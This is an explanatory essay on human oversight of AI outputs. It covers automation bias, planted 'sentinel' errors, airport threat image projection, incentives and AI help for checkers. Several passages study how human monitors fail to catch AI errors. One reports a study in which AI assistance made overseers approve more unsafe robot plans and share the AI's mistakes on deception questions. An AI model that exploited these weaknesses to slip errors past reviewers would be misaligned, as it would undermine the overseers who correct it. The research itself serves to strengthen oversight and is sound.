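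A mediocre AI can be useful, but that doesn't make it better than a good one. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) considers a laboratory researcher who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated and the researcher acts on every warning, together they will miss 6% of hazards. With an AI that misses 40%, they will miss 8%.

The calculation leaves out complacency, but it does show how much would cancel the AI's benefit. With the 70% AI, the researcher's own detection rate could fall from 80% to 33% before the pair missed more hazards than the researcher used to miss alone. With the 60% AI, it could fall only to 50%. The better AI therefore gives more protection against lower vigilance, provided that the errors are unrelated and false alarms do little harm.

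An aid also does more harm than good below a certain level of accuracy. In 2007, the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined earlier experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids and put this level at roughly 70% reliability. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, from the same year, explains that people rely less on an aid as it gets worse, but may keep relying on one that is less than about 75% reliable when they would do better to ignore it.

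The accuracy below which an AI leaves people worse off than no AI must depend on how well they do without help. An aid that is right 70% of the time could improve the decisions of someone who is right 60% of the time, but it could easily mislead someone who is right 90% of the time. Still, anyone who deliberately weakens an AI to keep people alert has limited room to do so. If they weaken it too much, its users will do worse than with no AI, because users don't reduce their reliance fast enough.

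### Restaurant inspections

A more accurate or sophisticated system sometimes brings no benefit because people don't follow it. In *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) worked with Boston's inspection department to compare three ways of choosing which restaurants to inspect: inspectors' own judgement, a simple algorithm that averaged each restaurant's past violations, and a more complex one that used machine learning and more data.

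Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) report in the published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, that both algorithms made substantially better predictions, with little sign that the added sophistication mattered. Neither led to better decisions, and inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to pursue the department's other goals. Their changes didn't improve outcomes overall.

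A city in this position might sensibly choose the simple algorithm because it is cheaper and easier to explain. But the inspectors relied too little on the algorithms, and a less accurate one would have given them more reason to ignore it.

### How people and AI compare across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences were measured in standard deviations so that tasks with different scores could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

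On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The experiments varied widely, so these averages don't show how often the combination outperformed the better of the two.

Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the analysis describes, used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. When looking for fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

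This pattern can occur even when a better AI makes the combination more accurate. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, and 75% of the time with an AI that is right 60% of the time. With a new AI that is right 90% of the time, the person is right 82% of the time. The combination goes from 5 points above the better partner to 8 points below it, but its own accuracy rises by 7 points. To show that a less accurate AI gives better joint results, an experiment has to compare the combinations with each other.

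The gap has not disappeared in later evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the original analysis found no overall gain or loss among experiments from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) again found a loss in an almost entirely new set of experiments, all with generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them.

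In this update, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that included a score for the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI helped people more when it was stronger than they were. We would expect the opposite if people's lower effort usually outweighed the AI's better advice, but this comparison is between different experiments and can't establish the cause.

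Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the results of selective automation, but the earlier experiments left it largely untested, since only three assigned separate parts in advance. In a reanalysis of the original studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* also found tentative signs that combinations did better when people learned whether their decisions had been right. If that holds, many experiments may underestimate what people could achieve with practice and feedback.

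### How the answer changes as AI overtakes people

None of the main experiments met all the conditions for the strong claim:

| Experiment | Did people add useful information? | Did people work much harder with less AI information? | Did people seldom overturn right advice? | Did less AI information help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Loans | No | No | No | Yes, with the right yes/no signal |
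| Radiology | Unclear | Unclear | No | For some cases |
| Restaurant inspections | Little sign of it | Unclear | No | No clear difference |

In all four, people overruled too much good advice. The recruiters did too, although they spent longer on each application with the weaker AI. A less accurate AI could still give better joint results in some settings, most plausibly with experts who have information of their own, trust good advice, and become careless when an AI is highly accurate. But an employer would need to test both AIs with its own staff before choosing the less accurate one.

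When people are clearly better than the AI, its help can make them even better, and a more accurate AI should usually help them more. Dividing the cases between people and the AI can help most when the two are about equally good but make different mistakes, as it did with GPT-4o.

A weaker AI with a human checker has almost no chance of matching an AI that is far more accurate. Suppose the best AI errs in 1% of cases and a weaker one errs in 5%. To beat the best AI, the checker would have to catch more than 80% of the weaker AI's errors without overturning any right answers. If the checker overturned just 1% of the right answers, they would have to catch more than 99% of the errors.

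Some organisations will have to leave every decision to a person anyway. In the fact-checking estimates, that rule lowers accuracy by 1.6 points with GPT-4o and by 3.7 points with Sol, the better AI, compared with selective automation. Even so, people who have to follow the rule are much more accurate with Sol than with GPT-4o.

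## Ways to keep people checking without making the AI worse

An employer using the most accurate AI available can still try to increase the share of its errors that people catch. People miss errors because the errors are rare or hard to see, because finding one brings little reward, or because a long run of good results has changed their habits. A remedy for one cause may not help with the others.

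### Planted errors

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often. Yin and colleagues propose showing workers more errors without changing the AI. In a share ρ of cases, which they call sentinel tasks, the employer replaces the AI's output with a wrong one. The worker knows ρ but not which cases are sentinel tasks, and earns a bonus b for each planted error they correct.

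A worker who responds sensibly to this scheme keeps increasing their effort e until

ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the extra reward the worker can expect from a little more effort. It depends on how much they value the bonus, μ(b), and on how quickly the catch rate rises with effort, q′(e). The right side is the extra burden of that effort. In the paper's example, the catch rate equals effort and the burden of effort is e²/2, so the worker's best choice is e = ρμ(b). The AI's error rate p does not appear in the formula.

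Suppose 5% of cases contain a planted error and the worker values the bonus for correcting one at 10 units. They will put in an effort of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and catch half of all errors, whether the AI errs in 10% of cases or 0.1%. For the worker described earlier, for whom catching half the errors takes $1 of effort per case, the bonus has to be $80. They correct one planted error in every 40 cases, so the employer pays an average of $2 per case. Getting the same effort by paying for each right answer would cost $398 per case if the AI erred in 1% of cases.

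The cost of the bonuses stays the same as the AI improves, but the benefit shrinks. At an error rate of 1%, the worker prevents about one wrong answer in 200 cases, so the bonuses are worth paying if a wrong answer does more than about $400 of damage. At an error rate of 0.1%, the damage has to exceed about $4,000. The employer also has to produce the sentinel tasks, and workers spend 5% of their time on cases whose answers the employer already knows.

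Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should lower the amount of evidence people want before they object. A checker with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who tries to make as many right decisions as possible misses 90% of errors when the error rate is 1%. Adding 100 planted errors to 1,000 ordinary outputs raises the error rate to 10%, and the checker's best criterion falls from 3.3 to 2.1. The checker then catches four or five of the ten real errors instead of one, but also raises about 18 false alarms on ordinary outputs instead of fewer than one.

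About 23 of the 1,000 ordinary decisions end up wrong if each false alarm overturns a right answer, and about 5 if a false alarm only prompts a second look. The AI working alone would get 10 wrong. Planting this many errors shifts the checker's criterion as much as persuading them that a miss is 11 times as bad as a false alarm, so it suits cancer screening better than work in which the two mistakes are about equally bad.

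The scheme depends on people not recognising the planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make them. An employer can alter the AI's output, for example by moving the box that a model has drawn around an object in a picture. It is easy to make many errors this way, but they may not resemble natural ones. The employer can also reuse real AI mistakes that somebody has corrected. These look natural, but somebody noticed all of them, so a worker could do well on them and still miss the kinds of error that nobody has caught.

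If workers can partly tell sentinel tasks from ordinary cases, their incentive to check the ordinary cases weakens but doesn't disappear. If a worker thinks an ordinary case has a 4% chance of being a sentinel task, instead of 5%, their catch rate on ordinary cases falls from 50% to 40%. If they can pick out every sentinel task before doing any work, they have no reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues argue that workers are unlikely to be able to do this when recognising a planted error takes the same careful reading as finding a real one, as in proofreading.

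They tested the scheme only in simulations. In one, based on a post-election survey, the scheme cut the budget needed for an estimate of a given precision by about 80%. It still did better than the alternatives when the simulated workers valued the bonus at only a quarter to three-quarters of what the employer assumed. But unlike many people in the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, the simulated workers never looked for a way to earn the bonus without checking.

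### Planted threats at airports

Many airports use threat image projection on working screeners. Software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales write in *One year later* that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors in 1964.

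Threat image projection makes threats less rare, gives screeners regular feedback and records how many planted threats each of them catches. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes an EU rule, followed by many airports, that requires screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate to take further training and pass a test before returning to work. Screeners therefore have a strong reason to look for planted threats, even without a bonus.

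At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of planted threats, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. These rates don't show how much planting threats helps, because no comparison group of screeners worked without them. Planted threats may also be easier to find than real ones.

The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic the planted threats looked in 600 of the images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they estimated that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. In some, a weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay in an implausible place, such as on top of a small purse. The estimate was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray but only 8% for threats added to bags, so airports could avoid most of the problem by adding threats only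 to bags.

The raters knew every image contained a planted threat and had spent an hour learning about the possible flaws, so they probably noticed more flaws than they would have at work. Even if screeners had caught every unrealistic threat, they would have needed to catch about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall, so flaws can't explain most of their success. At one European airport, screeners' scores on planted threats also predicted how well they did when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them.

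Planted threats also make the catch rate much easier to measure. An airport can collect 100 planted threats per screener without waiting for real ones, and if a screener catches 88 of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 93%. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study that used such data to track screeners through their shifts. When the workload was high, the catch rate fell by 2% in the first ten minutes and faster after that. Planted threats evidently don't eliminate the vigilance decrement, so screeners still need breaks.

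A planted threat can also be mistaken for a real one. Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, explains that the screening software normally flashes "This is a test" after a short delay. It failed to do so at Atlanta's Hartsfield-Jackson airport in April 2006. A screener saw what looked like an explosive and pressed a button that should have identified the image as a test, but nothing happened. Staff couldn't find the object in any of the bags. According to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*, officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, affecting at least 120 flights.

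A planted error in a patient's record could do real harm, unlike the planted bomb in Atlanta, which was only a picture. Suppose an employer plants 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the AI's own error rate is 1%, and the reviewer catches half of all errors. The reviewer then corrects about 5 real errors but leaves 25 planted ones in place. The software must therefore restore the right output whatever the reviewer decides. With a coding agent, it must also prevent any planted command from running, even if the user approves it.

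### Stakes and accountability

Employers can also reward right answers and penalise wrong ones. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

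In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The others faced no stakes. These are the shares of questions that people answered correctly:

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers on request | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| AI answers on request, with a reminder of the stakes at each question | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
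| AI answers always shown | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Among people with access to AI, stakes raised the share of right answers by five to seven percentage points, but these people still did much worse than those without AI. When people had to request the AI's answer, those facing stakes did so slightly less often. In the experiment with reminders, they requested it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people without stakes.

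In the same experiment, people with AI responded far too little to the stakes. With stakes, they got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 6 cents per question, when they could have lost nothing by declining them all. People without AI declined 41% of the questions and roughly broke even.

One reason may be that a penalty deters only people who suspect they are wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, people facing stakes averaged 74 out of 100 with AI and 38 without it.

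The results show that stakes can reduce reliance on bad advice, but they are weak evidence about rare errors, because the AI was almost always wrong. With an accurate AI, a 10-cent penalty would give people much less reason to check. The stakes were also small, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't know whether larger ones, or a risk to people's reputations, would have had a larger effect.

There is some evidence that accountability helps too. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), which found that people accountable for their accuracy relied less on an automated aid and less often made the mistake of following a recommendation despite evidence against it.

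When errors are rare, accountability could work better than a fine if people must be ready to explain any decision, because they then have a reason to look at the evidence even when the AI is right. If they have to explain only the decisions that turn out badly, their chance of being questioned falls with the error rate, as the chance of a fine does. If a manager questions them only when they overrule the AI, they have a good reason to follow it.

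### AI help for the checker

More motivation won't help people who can't tell a wrong output from a right one. One solution is to give them an AI assistant. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Its 3,957 questions resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether a household robot should carry out a task or whether a chatbot's message is deceptive.

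Some people answered without help. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, each with a short reason. A third group used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which split each question into smaller ones and filled in answers where its confidence was high. The researchers combined the answers of three people by taking the most common one. These combined answers were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's list and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions.

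These similar averages hide a large change in which questions people got right. The researchers had also tested each AI by itself, and their figures imply the following numbers of right answers per 1,000 questions:

| | People without help | People with that AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 347 questions that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| 653 questions that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| 366 questions that Gemini got wrong | 132 | 80 |
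| 634 questions that Gemini got right | 492 | 565 |

On the questions that Sonnet got wrong in the test, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without its help to 20.6% with it. This shows that people with help made more of the same mistakes as the AI, which makes them less useful as a check on it. The figures are not catch rates in the usual sense, because people without help never saw an answer from Sonnet. People with help saw answers that Sonnet produced separately, which could differ from its answers in the test, especially on two sets of questions for which only the tested version could search the web.

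People's choices from Sonnet's list are a closer measure of how often they catch its errors. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They would have done better by picking at random. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. They may have found the same wrong answers plausible, or found Sonnet's reasons for them convincing.

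AI help also made people more likely to approve dangerous plans. They rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for a household robot without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's list, and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions. Help made them more accurate on safe plans, so an employer who looked only at average accuracy could miss that they approved more dangerous ones, even though approving a fire hazard does more harm than rejecting a safe plan.

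Differences between the groups of people may explain part of the result, because the researchers recruited them in separate rounds and have no record showing random assignment. The effects also varied widely by type of question. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but Sonnet's list lowered it by 26 points on factual questions that call for a web search.

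Other kinds of help may preserve people's independence better. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues (2026) in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had gathered but not its verdict. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. This takes longer, but it forces people to think about the case before they can agree with the AI.

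A better display can save time without improving accuracy, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found when they redesigned the record of a web agent's work. In an earlier comparison of three summaries, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary organised around the task's specification, so the final design spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

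Speed improved by 0.65 standard deviations and accuracy by 0.18, while the confidence of people who missed an error rose by 0.85. The time saved is valuable if reviewers use it to check more cases. But the extra confidence could mislead a colleague who asks them how sure they are.

### Knowing where the AI fails

Drawing on Bastani and Cachon's work, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative favours specialised AI because people have more reason to check when they know where the errors are. In a discussion reported by Wharton Human AI Research, Cachon says that knowing when to delegate a task to AI is a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its work. A radiologist who knows which diseases an AI detects well can leave those to it and concentrate on the rest.

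An AI that makes more errors can be the better choice if its errors are predictable. Suppose one AI errs in 1% of cases, scattered at random, and a reviewer who rarely finds anything catches 10% of the errors. Nine errors per 1,000 cases get through. Another AI errs in 2% of cases, but all its errors fall within a recognisable 4% of cases. The reviewer reads those 40 cases carefully, catches 16 of the 20 errors and misses 4. This works only if the reviewer can recognise the difficult cases and knows how to solve them.

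When errors don't fall into an obvious category, the AI's confidence ratings may show which cases to check, provided they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration alone, which GPT-4o's ratings had in the fact-checking experiment, isn't enough. An AI that errs in 1% of cases and rates every answer at 99% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the reviewer find the errors.

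In the study by Shi and colleagues, a randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for Gemini, and it would be 50% if the ratings carried no information. Suppose an accurate AI had ratings as informative as Sonnet's, with the ratings for right and wrong answers following bell curves of equal width. A reviewer who checked the least confident fifth of its outputs would then see about half of the errors. That is much better than checking a random fifth, but the other half would go unchecked.

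The AI's uncertainty is also a poor guide to whether a person will do better than it. Shi and colleagues examined questions that Sonnet answered inconsistently over five attempts. When people and Sonnet disagreed on questions about different cultures, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. On reasoning puzzles, people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times. A hospital or bank would therefore need to test a measure of the AI's confidence on its own cases before using it to decide what people check.

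Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence signals and other settings for choosing between human and AI answers. Even with the rule that did best on the test questions, the combinations averaged 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Always choosing the right answer when the human or the AI had it would have added more than ten points. Three of the methods missed the same 59% or so of the corrections people could have supplied on questions about deception and dangerous actions, but only 3% to 4% on the other questions.

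Sometimes a visible feature of the output is more informative than a confidence score. The questions about cultures asked which of several statements were true. When people and Sonnet disagreed and Sonnet had marked more than one statement as true, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, people were right 20 times and Sonnet 133 times. A reviewer could easily follow a rule of checking the answers with more than one statement marked true.

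But the researchers found this pattern by looking back through the results, and it holds partly because 93% of the questions had exactly one true statement. It might not hold for other questions or a new version of the AI. An employer who teaches people where an AI fails therefore has to retest it after every update. Otherwise, people may keep checking the old weak points while new errors appear elsewhere.

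### Varying or withdrawing the automation

In the 1993 flight simulation, people monitored the gauges better when the software's reliability kept changing. Copying this directly would mean making the AI worse some of the time. Software that alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% reliability left people an average of 4.5 failures to catch in each block, so someone who caught 80% of them missed an average of 0.9. At a constant 87.5%, the software left only two failures, so someone who caught more than 55% of them would miss fewer than 0.9. Making an AI worse is even harder to justify when it errs in only 1% of cases.

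Another approach is to turn the automation off briefly without changing its accuracy. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this with the same kind of simulation in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. At first, all participants caught few of the software's failures. Some then took over the automated gauges for 10 minutes. When the automation returned, they caught significantly more failures than participants whose automation had run throughout. Handing the gauges back only to people who had been monitoring poorly also helped.

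This is encouraging evidence that people can break a habit of looking away, but the experiment followed participants for less than an hour afterwards. They were also doing three tasks at once, so the benefit may be smaller for someone who only reviews an AI's work.

Periodically removing access to AI might also preserve people's skills. Prasanna Tambe mentioned this in the Wharton discussion, but Wharton Human AI Research gives no data on whether it works. It could increase errors overall. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of cases, a person working alone errs in 10%, and the person catches 20% of the AI's errors. If they work without the AI on one case in 20, their catch rate on the other cases has to rise to about 68% to make up for the extra mistakes.

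Employers could avoid most of the decline in vigilance by having people complete some cases by hand and then compare their answers with the AI's. People would keep practicing the task, and each disagreement would give them a reason to recheck the case. The main drawback would be the extra time.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias, but the article doesn't set a minimum share of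 errors that they must catch.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to as late as 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The deadline for a particular system depends on the amended Act.

There is little evidence that awareness alone makes people better overseers. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed rare targets despite explicit warnings. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would be more willing to say "I don't know" if they were taught how language models fail.

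Having a person make the decision is not enough either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses Article 14 alongside an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), in which people made decisions about pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions. The experiment shows that people can make the decisions and still add little protection, although it did not test warnings.

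A warning about automation bias could help someone who has the time and knowledge to check but has stopped out of habit, though it doesn't make errors more common, easier to see or more rewarding to find. A provider could test whether the warning helps by planting errors and comparing the catch rates of overseers who have and haven't received it.
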